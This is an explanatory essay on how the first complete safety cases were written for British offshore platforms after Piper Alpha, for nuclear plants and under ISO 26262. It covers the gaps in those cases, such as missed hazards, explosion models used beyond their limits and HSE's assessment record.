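# What the first complete safety cases in offshore oil, nuclear power and car making revealed

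## What a safety case is and where the first complete ones were written

A safety case is a documented argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. The system can be an oil platform, a nuclear reactor, a set of operating procedures or the electronics behind a car's brakes. The company that builds or runs the system normally writes the case, and in some industries a regulator must accept it before the system may operate. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists rail, car making, nuclear power, aviation, medicine, oil and gas, and defence among the industries that have adopted safety cases.

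A complete safety case covers the whole system, from the list of hazards to the conclusion, while an ordinary safety study covers one part, such as a pressure vessel or a fire pump. Three groups made early attempts under very different rules: oil companies in the British North Sea after the Piper Alpha disaster of 1988, the operators of British nuclear reactors, and car makers working to ISO 26262, an international standard for the safety of vehicle electronics. Many of the systems already existed when work on their safety cases began, and the writers repeatedly found that something they needed to support their conclusion was missing.

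### Claim, argument and evidence

*A Methodology for Safety Case Development* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 1998) divides a safety case into claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement about a property of the system, for instance that a valve closes within ten seconds. The evidence for a claim can be established facts, assumptions, or smaller claims with their own support. The argument is the reasoning from the evidence to the claim. Since a smaller claim can serve as evidence for a larger one, a big case forms a tree, with one statement about the whole system at the top and test reports, calculations and inspection records at the bottom.

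Suppose a school caretaker claims that a stepladder is safe enough for a 90-kilogram colleague to change a light bulb in a corridor. The evidence is a manufacturer's label with a maximum load of 150 kilograms, a check that morning that found no cracks and a sound locking bar, and a level floor. The argument is that the ladder should hold because the manufacturer tested it with more weight than it will carry today, and the test still applies because the ladder is undamaged and stands on level ground. The same ladder would need a new argument on wet grass. Kelly (2003) makes this point with a house brick in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management*, since nobody can argue that a brick is safe without first saying what people will do with it.

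Bishop and Bloomfield distinguish three types of argument. Deterministic arguments apply fixed rules to reach a yes or no, as in a formal proof that a program meets its specification. Probabilistic arguments use statistics to reach a number. Qualitative arguments rest on things like staff experience or compliance with good practice. Bishop and Bloomfield also recommend supporting an important claim with two independent arguments, so that the claim still has support if one of them is flawed.

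The argument is the part of a safety case that writers most easily leave out. Kelly, who had reviewed a number of industrial cases, describes documents with hundreds of pages of fault trees (diagrams of how component failures combine into an accident) but little explanation of how those pages relate to the safety objectives, so the reader has to guess. In Kelly's view, a document can therefore have "Safety Case" on its cover without being one.

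### Rules, goals and "reasonably practicable"

The older way to regulate a dangerous industry is prescription, which means writing detailed rules and sending inspectors to check compliance. Wilkinson (2002), in *Safety Cases*, gives the example of Britain's Power Press Regulations of 1965, which forbade anyone to use a press after setting its tools until an appointed person had inspected and tested every safety device on it. The Factories Act of 1961 used goal-setting instead, requiring factories to fence dangerous machinery securely without specifying which parts or how. A safety case regime takes goal-setting much further by requiring the company to identify the hazards, choose the precautions and argue that they are sufficient.

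Prescriptive rules have a good record where the hazard is familiar. Many people credited the power press rules, backed by active inspectors, with a dramatic fall in accidents, though Wilkinson doubts that anyone did the research to isolate the cause. Kelly adds that a detailed rule is itself a compressed safety argument, made by a third party, that meeting the requirement gives some degree of safety. Under a safety case regime, the company has to make the argument itself and write it down. It is still regulated. Offshore, once the regulator has accepted a case, the operator commits an offence by running the installation in a way that departs from it.

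British law places these duties on a duty holder, the company legally responsible for an installation and its safety case. Offshore, that is the operator of a fixed platform or the owner of a mobile rig. The duty holder must reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. Barrell explained the test in *Control of Major Hazards Offshore* in 1992, when he was head of the offshore division of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. The company may weigh a risk against the time, trouble, cost and physical difficulty of avoiding it, but it may stop reducing the risk only when the cost is so far out of proportion to the risk that nobody could reasonably expect it to pay. The company bears the burden of proof. It would find it very hard to refuse a £10,000 valve that removes a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of a death, but not a £10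 million wall that removes a one-in-a-million chance.

Quantitative risk assessment (QRA) provides the numbers needed for such comparisons by estimating how often accidents will happen and how many people they will harm. Analysts list accident scenarios, estimate a frequency and a death toll for each, and add up the results. Suppose they expect a certain gas leak to ignite once in 1,000 years and kill ten of the 100 people aboard a platform. That scenario adds 10 × 1/1,000, or 0.01 deaths a year, to the platform's potential loss of life, which is the expected number of deaths aboard per year. Individual risk is the estimated chance per year that one exposed person is killed. Mansfield, in *Proposed Offshore Safety Cases*, estimates that an offshore worker spends about 4,000 of the year's 8,760 hours on the installation. Each worker's risk from this scenario is therefore 1/1,000 × 10/100 ×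 4,000/8,760, or roughly 1 in 22,000 a year.

Figures from quantitative risk assessment (QRA) look more reliable than they are. Barrell wanted companies to use QRA to rank and balance risks, alongside engineering judgement and never mechanically. Wilkinson describes a gas platform whose main export pipeline ran through a corridor next to the living quarters. A QRA appeared to show that the risk warranted no changes, but good engineering practice supported making them, and the platform got stronger blast walls, stronger pipe supports and an automatic system for releasing the gas pressure.

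### Piper Alpha and the Cullen report

Piper Alpha was a production platform in the British North Sea, operated by Occidental Petroleum. Vielvoye (1990) summarises how Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, reconstructed the events of 6 July 1988. The platform had two pumps for condensate, a light, highly flammable liquid that comes up with natural gas. When one stopped, the night shift tried to start the other, which colleagues had shut down for maintenance. They did not know that a pressure safety valve was missing from its relief line or that the cover fitted in the valve's place was not leak-tight. Condensate escaped and exploded. Cullen had to infer much of this because most of the equipment lay on the seabed and key witnesses were dead.

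The platform had a permit-to-work system, which required centrally issued written permission for each job so that one crew's work did not endanger another's. It failed that day, as did the handover between shifts. The first explosion knocked out the main power supply and the control room. Fire water failed soon afterwards. Occidental kept the diesel fire pumps on manual control while divers were working, despite a recommendation to change this practice. Opposition MP Frank Dobson told the House of Commons that gas pipelines went on discharging into the fire (Hansard, 1990). Many of the crew waited in the accommodation block, and nobody made a systematic attempt to lead them out. The disaster killed 167 men. Most of the 61 survivors climbed down ropes and hoses or jumped into the sea.

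Officials from the Department of Energy had inspected Piper Alpha in June 1987 and June 1988. Cullen called the inspections "superficial to the point of being little use as a test of safety". He blamed understaffing and poor guidance in part, but he also questioned whether that type of inspection could ever reveal how well a company managed safety. He was also critical of the regulations, many of which imposed solutions and lagged behind the technology. He saw a danger that companies would put compliance ahead of safety in the wider sense and reject sound innovations.

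His report appeared on 12 November 1990 with 106 recommendations, and the government accepted all of them. The main one was that every operator should formally assess its installation and present the assessment to the regulator as a safety case. According to Hansard, the case had to cover the company's safety management system, its controls on major hazards, and the arrangements for refuge, evacuation and rescue. Responsibility for offshore safety moved to HSE. New regulations were mainly to set goals, though Cullen expected some detailed rules to remain.

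An offshore platform needs a temporary refuge, a protected place where the crew can shelter until the emergency is controlled or they evacuate. Onshore plants have no close equivalent, because people on land can usually walk away from a fire. Mansfield describes a platform as a hotel, heliport, dock, refinery, pipeline terminal, power station and drilling unit on an island that is often smaller than a football field. Cullen therefore asked for specific analyses of fire, of smoke and gas entering the accommodation, of the vulnerability of emergency systems, and of evacuation. Companies were to begin some of these at once, before any regulations existed.

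Operators of major chemical plants onshore had been writing safety reports since 1984, under rules that followed the explosion at Flixborough in 1974 and the dioxin release at Seveso in Italy in 1976. Barrell stressed that an onshore company only had to supply certain information, whereas an offshore duty holder had to demonstrate that its arrangements were adequate, and the regulator had to decide whether to accept the demonstration.

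### The offshore timetable

Ministers made *The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* on 16 November 1992, and nearly all the provisions came into force on 31 May 1993. Companies had until 30 November 1993 to submit a safety case for each existing installation. They could then keep operating without an accepted case until 30 November 1995, after which doing so became an offence.

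Both deadlines produced a rush. *Experiences of U.K. safety changes* (Knott, 1993) reported in September 1993 that companies had submitted cases for fewer than a quarter of the more than 200 installations. All 216 cases arrived on time, according to HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995). HSE had accepted only 89 by the end of March 1995. *Offshore Northern Europe U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges* (Baily, 1996) gives a total of 225 acceptances by the November 1995 deadline, so more than half came in the last eight months.

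HSE refused none of them, but it accepted many on the basis of promised improvements to both the analysis and the hardware, so the record makes the cases look somewhat better than they were. The owner of one drilling rig, having failed to demonstrate that the risks to people were tolerable, withdrew the case and stopped offering the rig for work in Britain. Acceptance was also a limited judgement. Guidance for inspectors on a later version of the rules, HSE's *The offshore installations (safety case) regulations 2005*, states that acceptance does not mean the installation is safe, and that to "demonstrate" something is to show it rather than prove it.

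### Nuclear reactors and cars

British nuclear operators had worked under a licensing system for decades by then. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation*, the system grew out of the 1957 Windscale fire, in which a plutonium-production reactor burned for several hours. Parliament passed the first Nuclear Installations Act, and the government set up the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate. A company needs a licence to run a nuclear plant, and a standard licence condition requires it to produce and maintain an adequate safety case. The operator has to justify safety to the inspectorate. According to *Licensing of PWR's in the United Kingdom*, the inspectorate worked from published general principles rather than detailed rules and wanted operators to examine every potential sequence of faults. For a new station, the operator submits the case in stages.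 At Sizewell B, Kelly notes, the inspectorate's process required one before the first fuel was loaded, another before the reactor first generated power, and a third before it supplied the national grid.

ISO 26262, first published in 2011, applies to safety-related electrical and electronic systems in passenger cars. It requires a development project to produce a set of documents and other results, called work products. One of these is the safety case, which draws on the others to argue that the system meets its safety requirements. The standard also calls for an assessment by people with some independence from the developers, though they may usually work for the same company. It does not require a regulator to accept the case, so a weak argument that an offshore inspector would have sent back can pass if the company's own assessors accept it.

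"First complete" means something slightly different in each industry. In offshore oil, it is the first case for a whole installation under the 1992 Regulations. Old British reactors had safety papers from early in their lives, so for them it is the first case in which the operator combined those papers into one argument for the whole plant. Wilkinson recalls that the case for an older nuclear site could consist of thousands of separate documents. In car making, it is a company's first case for an entire vehicle system under the 2011 standard, from the hazard analysis to the final assessment.

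The timing of a safety case matters as much as its scope, because engineers who write one during design can still change the design. Kelly cites the Alpha Reduction Plant at the Sellafield nuclear site, where designers twice completed a firm proposal before anyone considered the safety case, and both times had to start again because the proposal had serious safety problems. The third design, which took account of the case from the outset, was acceptable. A retrospective safety case is written for a system already built or in service, so the engineers writing it have to argue for the design they were given, often without a record of why the original engineers chose it. The 216 offshore cases of 1993 were all retrospective. Companies had submitted only 13 design cases by March 1995, and HSE complained that some came too late to influence the project.

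### Five kinds of gap

A gap is anything missing that the conclusion of a safety case depends on. The early cases and the accident that prompted many of them provide examples of five kinds of gap.

- A missing hazard is a way for an accident to happen that nobody put on the list. For the caretaker's stepladder it might be a door that opens into the corridor.
- A missing fact is information that the argument or the people relying on it need and do not have. The night shift on Piper Alpha lacked one when they started a pump without knowing about the absent valve. In an old plant it may be a lost drawing.
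- A model is invalid when engineers use a calculation or a set of data outside the conditions that support it. Wilkinson doubts, for instance, that failure rates gathered from ordinary valves hold for the very large, individually made shutdown valves on offshore platforms.
- A step of reasoning is missing when the evidence does not lead to the conclusion that someone has drawn from it. Occidental's managers heard of no problems with the permit-to-work system and took the silence to mean that it was working.
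- A safeguard can exist on paper and fail when the crew needs it. Piper Alpha had a water deluge system for fighting fires, but even with the pumps running, scale would have blocked a substantial number of its heads.

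## Finding the hazards on a whole offshore platform

*The Application of Risk Assessment to Existing Installations* (Cox, 1990) reports that nobody had carried out a full risk analysis of a platform in British waters before Piper Alpha. Engineers had studied isolated design questions, such as whether a large gas pipeline justified a valve on the seabed. The 1992 Regulations required each company to demonstrate that it had identified every hazard that could cause a major accident on its installations, some of which had started up around 1970.

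Cox groups the events that can start an offshore accident under eight headings: leaks from process equipment, blowouts (uncontrolled flows from a well), leaks from risers (the pipes between the seabed and the platform), ship collisions, structural failures, environmental loads such as storm waves, dropped objects, and failures of utilities such as electrical power. For a particular platform, analysts expand these headings into several hundred specific events, each representing a family of similar accidents. A leak from a 25-millimetre hole might represent all the medium-sized leaks in one part of the plant, and the analysts give it their combined frequency. If the analysts overlook a family, its risk counts as zero in the total.

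Norwegian engineers had been making such lists for new platforms since 1981, when their regulator published guidelines for them. Cox compares two Norwegian platforms to show the guidelines' effect. Statfjord A, which predates them, is square and somewhat cluttered. Gullfaks A, which came after them, is elongated, with the accommodation well away from the hazardous plant and straight escape routes along its whole length. British companies could not change the layout of platforms already standing in the sea. Even modest upgrades added risks from helicopter flights, diving and construction work next to live plant, and Cox wanted companies to subtract those risks from the benefit.

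### Twenty-eight installations at once

Wendes wrote *One Company's Experience of Formal Safety Assessment & Preparation of Offshore Safety Cases* in 1992, after eighteen months of preparing safety cases at BP. The company had 26 installations operating in British waters and two under construction, ranging from large oil platforms with 200 people aboard to small gas platforms that normally had no crew. Safety cases for new designs mostly brought together studies that the designers had done anyway. But the existing installations all needed retrospective cases at the same time, when the whole industry was short of experienced analysts.

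BP had accepted for some years that good engineering practice, approved standards, certification and inspection were not enough to identify every sequence of events that might lead to a major accident. Its engineers began with the four studies that Cullen wanted companies to carry out "forthwith".

| Study | What BP's engineers did |
|---|---|
| Fire risk analysis | Listed which sections of the process system ran through each area, modelled the worst credible fire and explosion in that area, and looked for critical weaknesses |
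| Emergency systems review | Chose the systems to examine, worked out how each could fail, and assessed what the accidents from the fire analysis would do to the vulnerable parts |
| Smoke and gas ingress review | Surveyed the ventilation, doors and other openings in the walls, and judged whether they were adequate |
| Evacuation, escape and rescue | Described the existing arrangements, compared them with current and proposed standards, and assessed them first without an accident and then in a set of accident scenarios |

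These were mainly qualitative studies. The engineers relied on judgement, supported by readily available models of fires and explosions, and wanted above all to find any critical weakness quickly. They calculated how often each accident would happen later, and only where judgement and modelling had not settled a question. BP also wanted to know all the hazards on an installation before choosing any remedies, so that it did not concentrate on whichever problem came up first. This was difficult because a company that hoped to finish its modifications by the regulator's target date had to commit money to them before it submitted the safety case.

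BP prepared the safety case for one installation, Forties Charlie, before the others as a pilot, which Wendes calls a useful exercise. Shell did the same with Cormorant A, possibly the most complex platform in the British North Sea. Its manager reasoned that a case for such a platform would be a model for all the rest, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *U.K. Pressing Campaign to Improve Offshore Safety* (1994). Wendes, however, found it difficult to apply one set of official guidance to so many types of installation, and doubted that standards for the refuge on a large platform would suit a small one.

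### Evacuation before fire

The fire analysis should have come first and the evacuation study last, because nobody can judge an escape route without knowing which fires might block it. BP had to do the evacuation studies before the fire analysis. Cullen had allowed companies with many installations at most 12 months for the evacuation studies, and other companies less. By the time BP had set up a team and prepared a method, it had about eight months left for 25 installations, or roughly ten days for each. Wendes says BP could not have met the deadline if it had waited for the fire analysis.

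Doing the evacuation study before the fire results were available caused only limited problems, because most of such a study does not depend on fires. Engineers can count lifeboats, check them against a standard and time a walk to the helideck on an ordinary day. For the last step, however, the engineers had to pick accident scenarios before the fire analysis had shown which ones mattered. BP split the review of emergency systems into two phases so that the second could use the fire results. It ran the smoke study separately because the fire analysis barely covered how smoke and gas move.

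Amoco's engineers and their consultants had 18 installations to assess by the same deadline, and they started with "almost a clean sheet of paper". *Analytical Methods and Working Experience with Post-Cullen Analysis* (Forster and Wong, 1992) describes their method. For each installation, the team chose 10 to 15 fires. Typical examples were a jet of burning methane from a 25-millimetre hole, at about 20 times atmospheric pressure, and a burning pool of diesel five metres across. The team calculated how far the heat would reach and laid the result over a plan of the deck. They treated a heat flux of 4 kilowatts per square metre, which blisters skin in 30 seconds, as the limit for safe passage on a short escape route. They then graded each route to the crew's assembly point as good, moderate or poor.

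Forster and Wong give the results for a hypothetical but typical platform where the crew assembled in the control room. In a pool fire, the routes to it were poor from every part of the main deck. Amoco found similar problems on its real installations, so it stopped using one control room as the main assembly point and sent people to a safer refuge, usually in the accommodation. It also added smoke hoods at strategic places and an extra door on a sheltered side of an accommodation block.

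The method could overstate or understate the danger. The team assumed that every leak ignited at once and that equipment gave no shelter from the heat, which made the routes look worse than they were. Later calculations showed that these fires were fairly unlikely. The team also assumed that no accident would escalate and that solid decks would confine each fire to one level, and it left explosions to the full safety case. On Piper Alpha, however, an explosion in one module broke through into the next and ruptured another pipe there. Amoco's studies were therefore a good way to find faults such as a missing door by November 1991, but they could not show that a crew would survive a major accident.

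### What BP could not yet analyse

Wendes lists four subjects that BP did not feel confident enough to tackle rigorously with numbers:

- how smoke and gas would move around the platform and get into the temporary refuge;
- other ways in which the refuge could become uninhabitable, such as excessive heat;
- loss of the facilities that the people in charge need to command an emergency;
- human factors, meaning how people would behave and what mistakes they might make.

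Piper Alpha had made these subjects urgent, partly because smoke had entered the accommodation where many of the crew were waiting. The 1992 Regulations required each case to describe how the company would protect people from heat, smoke, toxic gas and fumes while they waited in the refuge, and the refuge's facilities for monitoring and controlling the incident. A company could describe all this without being able to calculate whether the arrangements would work.

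Mansfield explains that part of the problem was that earlier researchers had concentrated on chemical plants on land, where the main worry was harm to the public some distance away. They had studied the distant effects of explosions and how gases heavier than air drift downwind. Offshore analysts needed to know what happened within a few metres of a leak, as methane, which is lighter than air, spread between walls, decks and pipes. They also needed research on how smoke travels and how it affects people physically and psychologically.

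Smoke was still a problem after the first round of cases. In early 1994, Barrell still listed smoke and gas ingress and the provision of refuges among the technical problems the industry already knew about. HSE later published *Modelling smoke and gas ingress into offshore temporary refuges*, which describes a model for estimating when a refuge becomes impaired.

BP soon had more results than it could use for the things it could analyse. It had intended a full QRA as a last resort, but the draft regulations of February 1992 contained numerical criteria that a company could hardly meet without one. BP expected to need four consultancies working in parallel. It asked them to keep in view how the refuge could fail, whether people could reach it, and whether they could leave the platform. Wendes feared that these questions would otherwise "get lost in a sea of individual risk estimates". BP also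 refused to use some "black box" software, because it wanted its engineers to understand how each accident would unfold on a particular installation.

### How complete a list can be

Amerada Hess finished a trial safety case in January 1992 for a floating production vessel called AH001. Its team concentrated on escapes of oil and gas and on dropped objects. It studied 36 escape scenarios, including equipment failures, process faults and mistakes during jobs such as changing a filter. It also worked out that a falling load could threaten the vessel only by hitting one of the flexible pipes that connected it to the seabed. An in-house team then studied what the cranes lifted, how often and by which route, and the company rerouted some loads and improved its loading procedures. These changes to daily work were cheap, and an inspection of the vessel's steelwork would probably not have led to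 them.

The engineer in charge told Oil & Gas Journal that the team had identified all the hazards with the potential to cause a major accident. Amoco's safety manager, Norman Wong, disagreed in the same article: "No hazard identification process can ever be entirely complete." He recommended cautious estimates to leave a safety margin for any hazards the team had missed.

Wong was right about completeness, but his remedy protects against only some of the hazards that engineers miss. If they overestimate the explosions on their list, they may build a stronger wall that also withstands an explosion they never considered. But that wall won't protect a technician in a room on the other side of the platform, where nobody expected an explosion. Formal methods for searching a whole installation were also new. *Can We Identify Potential Major Hazards?* (Crawley, Grant and Green, 1992) described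 a recently developed technique for finding the hazards inherent in an offshore layout.

Companies also had to decide where an installation ended. Conoco operated a gas-gathering system with a cluster of linked platforms and several smaller satellites, some of which belonged to other companies. It divided the system according to its offshore managers' responsibilities. One case covered all the bridge-linked platforms under a single manager, and another covered five similar satellites. When a mobile rig came to drill at a satellite, it needed its own case, and a third case had to cover the rig and satellite working side by side.

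A safety case that deals only with a rig can leave out hazards from outside it, such as gas drifting across from a platform. The Regulations therefore required a safety case for combined operations. But they exempted any operation that would end before 30 November 1995, and HSE had received only three of these cases by March 1995.

### The explosions that companies overlooked

HSE's specialists saw something that no single company could, which was how the whole industry had gone about the same task. Brighton, Fearnley and Brearley (1995), in *HSE Assessment of Explosion Risk Analysis in Offshore Safety Cases*, drew on about 250 cases. Every company had recognised the danger of high-pressure gas. Some had forgotten that oil or condensate escaping under pressure can form an explosive mist, as can diesel and other fuels. Brighton and colleagues list further explosion hazards that companies often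 overlooked:

- hydrogen from batteries and from the units that make chlorine out of seawater;
- cylinders of flammable gas, such as the acetylene that welders use;
- accidental detonation of explosives;
- air getting into process vessels during maintenance, or into the flare system that burns off waste gas;
- oil contamination inside compressed-air vessels and other high-pressure equipment;
- vessels of volatile liquid that burst when a fire heats them, releasing a cloud of vapour that can ignite.

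Under the Regulations, any explosion that could kill or seriously injure someone was a major hazard, so all of these belonged in the safety case. Brighton and colleagues do not say how many companies missed each one, and the cases were confidential, so nobody outside HSE could count. The list suggests that the omissions happened because analysts commonly began with an inventory of the equipment that contained oil and gas, then looked up how often each item leaked. That inventory would not include a battery room, a box of explosives or a tank of compressed air. The missed hazards were familiar, and simple precautions would have dealt with many of them.

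The same shortcut hid the causes of leaks. An operator cannot tell from the average failure rate for a type of valve that sand is wearing away the pipework on this platform, or that one maintenance job is particularly easy to get wrong. Brighton and colleagues wanted companies to identify the dominant causes in each situation. They thought many owners of mobile drilling rigs had done better, because those owners had paid more attention to how crews prevent blowouts.

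### Why the questions stopped at the safety valve

Many companies had already looked for causes in a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, in which a team goes through the drawings of a plant section by section and asks what would happen if the flow, pressure or temperature departed from its intended value. Brighton and colleagues noticed that teams tended to stop asking once they came to a protective device. For example, if the pressure in a vessel could rise too far and the drawing showed a relief valve, the team did not ask what would happen if the valve failed.

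This can easily happen because the team wants to know whether the design can cope with a disturbance, the designer has included a valve for that purpose, and the team has hundreds more disturbances to check. But a drawing shows only that a valve should be there. On the night of the Piper Alpha disaster, a safety valve was missing from its relief line, and the drawings did not show this.

Suppose the pressure in a vessel rises dangerously once every ten years and the relief valve fails to open one time in 100. An unrelieved surge then happens about once in 1,000 years. If maintenance slips and the valve fails one time in ten, an unrelieved surge happens about once in 100 years. A HAZOP team that ends its analysis at the valve does not learn how much the risk depends on it, and cannot tell the maintenance crew how reliable it has to be. A measurable requirement like this is called a performance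 standard, and may specify how fast a valve must close, how often it may fail, or how long a wall must withstand a fire.

The QRA could have filled this gap, because its analysts estimated what happens after a leak, but Brighton and colleagues found that its connection to the HAZOP was often obscure. The safety case did not combine the HAZOP team's knowledge of what might go wrong in everyday operation with the QRA analysts' knowledge of how bad the results could be. Assumptions about how well the safeguards worked could also be buried in a supporting document. If a calculation assumes that a shutdown system acts within a certain time, the people who test the system need to know that time. Otherwise, they may accept a slower response without noticing that it makes the calculation wrong.

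Brighton and colleagues suggested that a company could set out its hazards in one table, with a reference number for each, instead of sending the reader to "bulky tomes containing pages and pages of event trees". The row for gas entering the refuge, for example, would give the likely harm and frequency, then list the precautions: strict control of any modification that brings a possible leak closer, gas detectors at the air inlet that shut down the ventilation, and a means of cutting off the electricity inside. An inspector could quickly see whether anything was missing, and a technician could see which equipment mattered.

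### What HSE asked companies to change

HSE began with 61 priority cases, which it called exemplars, including at least one from each operator. It wanted other companies to learn from its comments and its own staff to practise. Barrell told Oil & Gas Journal that some submissions had pages or whole sections missing or in the wrong order. He thought this was easy to fix, but wondered whether those companies ran the rest of their business the same way.

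If informal discussion did not settle an assessor's concern, HSE sent the company an issue note. A level 1 note meant HSE could not accept the case until the company resolved the issue, and a level 2 note meant the issue might prevent acceptance. Lower levels covered requests for information and reports on progress. By 31 March 1995, HSE had sent 13 level 1 notes and 575 level 2 notes, and companies had resolved all but 43 of them. The numbers had fallen sharply since May 1994, after HSE changed how it used the notes, so they are a poor guide to whether the cases were improving.

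For a limited number of cases, HSE also sorted the notes by subject and by result. About 45 per cent concerned engineering, 40 per cent hazard analysis and risk assessment, and 15 per cent management systems. Only about 10 per cent led to a tangible improvement, meaning an engineering change or a significant change in management. Another 45 per cent led the company to clarify its argument, and the remaining 45 per cent ended when the company supplied more information.

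Nine out of ten notes changed only the paperwork. Some managers complained about this, but the figure does not prove their complaint justified. The clarified arguments and additional information may have supplied missing steps of reasoning and missing facts, which a safety case needs. Many answers may also have just sent HSE a document the company already had on file. HSE's figures do not separate these two possibilities, or show whether the sample included the lower-level notes, many of which were themselves requests for information.

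The tangible changes are easier to judge. HSE lists twelve examples, which cost between about £10,000 and £8 million each.

HSE's questions led directly to better equipment on two installations. On a floating production platform, the questions were about catastrophic failure of the mooring system, and the company replaced six mooring lines. On a semi-submersible drilling rig, which floats on partly submerged hulls, the owner could not show that the crew could pump out the lower pump rooms after a flood. The rig got more valve controls and a battery back-up, and some of the existing controls were moved.

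The owner of a jack-up rig, which stands on legs lowered to the seabed, had made fundamental mistakes in its QRA, and the assessors found that the numbers could not support the conclusion. The owner had to search for hazards again, redo much of the analysis and resubmit those parts of the case. HSE does not record whether this work led to any change on the rig.

On two other drilling rigs, the equipment for removing gas from drilling mud did not meet British standards. One owner replaced it and the other modified it. An inspector checking against those standards could have found the same fault, so not every improvement under the new regime came from the new kind of argument.

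The most drastic result was the withdrawal of one drilling rig from the British market. HSE had objected to the risks to its crew and to the owner's lack of commitment to upgrading it. Withdrawal meant that nobody in British waters faced the rig's risks, but it did not make the rig safer for a crew elsewhere.

### Problems that ran through many cases

Some weaknesses were so common that HSE raised them with the whole industry. One was reliance on certificates of fitness. Under the older rules, an outside body surveyed and certified each installation, and companies cited the certificate as evidence that the hardware was sound. HSE questioned how much justification a certificate provided. A case might claim, for instance, that a support would survive a particular fire for an hour. A certificate of compliance with general guidance would not establish that unless the surveyors had considered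 the same fire. New regulations were to replace certification with independent verification of the hardware, but they did not take full effect in time for the first cases. According to Baily, the regulations on design and construction came into force on 30 June 1996, seven months after the deadline for acceptance.

HSE also found a lack of meaningful performance standards, especially for fire and gas detection and for the coatings and barriers that protect steel from fire. Companies still had difficulty setting them in August 1996. Other problems concerned only certain installations or data, such as the watertightness of jack-up rigs and the models for ship collisions. HSE accepted the cases anyway and left these problems for later work with the industry.

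### Two hundred acceptances and no refusals

The procedure helps explain why HSE refused no cases. Barrell explained that HSE could reject a case only if the company had failed to resolve an issue note, and that every company would first have the chance to do so. A company with a weak case could therefore keep answering questions, promise improvements or withdraw. The November 1995 deadline gave it good reason to do one of these, and the rig that was withdrawn had in effect been refused.

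HSE made little use of its legal powers during the assessments. Hansard (1995) records that in the two years to March 1995, HSE's offshore division issued 56 improvement notices, which order a company to put something right. According to HSE, only one installation had received such a notice as a result of a safety case assessment. This could mean either that negotiation was working or that the assessors were reluctant to compel changes.

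HSE argued that it might have had its greatest influence before it read the safety cases. Companies knew that specialists would examine their cases, so they had a strong incentive to find problems and propose remedies themselves. Some managers said this had led to constructive arguments inside their companies. The effect is plausible, but HSE was evaluating its own regime and admitted that the effect was hard to measure.

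The required improvements suggest that the scrutiny was serious, at least where the company had already carried them out. They are stronger evidence than the lack of refusals, which suggests leniency. Replacing a mooring line, for example, reduces risk however the safety case is judged. But many safety cases were accepted on the basis of promised improvements, which are weaker evidence. Baily reports that the industry later reconsidered some of these promises as market conditions changed and it tried to cut costs. Inspectors then had to judge whether the proposed alternatives were as good.

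### Design cases that came too late

BP submitted the first design safety case, for its new Andrew platform, more than two years before it expected to produce oil. The team had identified hazards, assessed human factors and tested the layout in a wind tunnel. It planned to deal with HSE's comments before construction began.

Some other design cases came too late partly because several projects were well under way before the requirement existed, which was a temporary problem. HSE identified a more lasting problem in the amount of detail that companies included. A company that wants to submit a thorough case has to wait for the design to develop, and by then it has fixed the layout and may have ordered the equipment. If it submits earlier, it can still move the accommodation away from the gas compressors, but it has less detail to show the assessors.

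The Regulations left the timing largely to the company. Barrell had intended the submission periods to allow discussion before anyone made irrevocable decisions, but HSE did not formally accept or refuse design cases, so it could influence a design only by commenting in time. It took no enforcement action over late design cases during the transitional period and planned to discuss with the industry how much detail an early case needed. Meanwhile, companies were adopting faster project schedules to save money, and HSE foresaw that some would soon buy platforms off the shelf. Early cases were also technically weaker because designers had not yet drawn the small pipes and cable trays, which can greatly increase the pressure of an explosion.

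## Explosion models used beyond their tested limits

Once a company had listed its explosion hazards, it had to estimate how often each would happen and how many people it would kill. Analysts did this in steps: how much gas leaked and how often, how it spread, whether it ignited, how far the pressure rose, what broke, and who died. Each step used the result of the one before, so an early error carried through to the estimated death toll. In their review for HSE, Brighton and colleagues concluded that predicting the pressure of one specified explosion was difficult but well defined. They often found it harder to work out where a company's frequencies had come from.

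### Leaks, clouds and sparks

Analysts could not model every possible hole, so they usually chose three or four sizes, with leak rates from less than 1 kilogram a second to more than 50. To estimate how often leaks would happen, they counted the flanges, valves and pumps and multiplied by average failure rates. Some companies had skipped the count, and a later review predicted significantly more leaks than they had. Even a careful count could be wrong by a factor of two. Companies with existing platforms could check the result against the few leaks a year that a platform's crew typically reports, and some predictions turned out to be too low.

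Brighton and colleagues give a typical ratio of 90 small leaks to 9 medium and 1 large. Some safety cases covered only the larger holes, such as those wider than 25 millimetres, without showing that smaller leaks were harmless. The table applies the ratio to a platform with two leaks a year. Its chances of explosion and death tolls are illustrative.

| Leak size | Leaks per year | Chance that a leak explodes | Explosions per year | Deaths per explosion | Deaths per year |
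|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1.8 | 0.1% | 0.0018 | 1 | 0.0018 |
| Medium | 0.18 | 1% | 0.0018 | 3 | 0.0054 |
| Large | 0.02 | 10% | 0.0020 | 10 | 0.0200 |
| All | 2 | | 0.0056 | | 0.0272 |

An analyst who leaves out small leaks omits about a third of the explosions but only 7 per cent of the deaths. If a small explosion on this platform could break a neighbouring gas pipe, and so killed five people on average, small leaks would cause about a quarter of the deaths. The analyst would still calculate 0.0254 deaths a year whether or not the pipe could break, and so would miss its effect on the risk.

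*Risk informed decision support in development projects (RISP)* (Fløttum, Garstad and colleagues, 2019), a report for oil companies operating off Norway, advises that analysts can normally ignore leaks below 0.5 kilograms a second. Hole size alone cannot show whether a leak is below that limit, because the rate also depends on the pressure. By the standard formula for gas escaping at the speed of sound, a 25-millimetre hole in a methane system at 100 times atmospheric pressure releases about 7 kilograms a second. A company that ignored every hole up to that size could therefore miss leaks more than ten times the limit.

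HSE and the industry had begun collecting leak reports in a shared database, and the data support the ratio fairly well. Fløttum and colleagues list 2,855 process leaks in British waters between 1992 and 2015. About 95 per cent were below 1 kilogram a second, 4 per cent were between 1 and 10, and 1 per cent were larger. Only two exceeded 100 kilograms a second, so analysts still have little evidence about the worst leaks.

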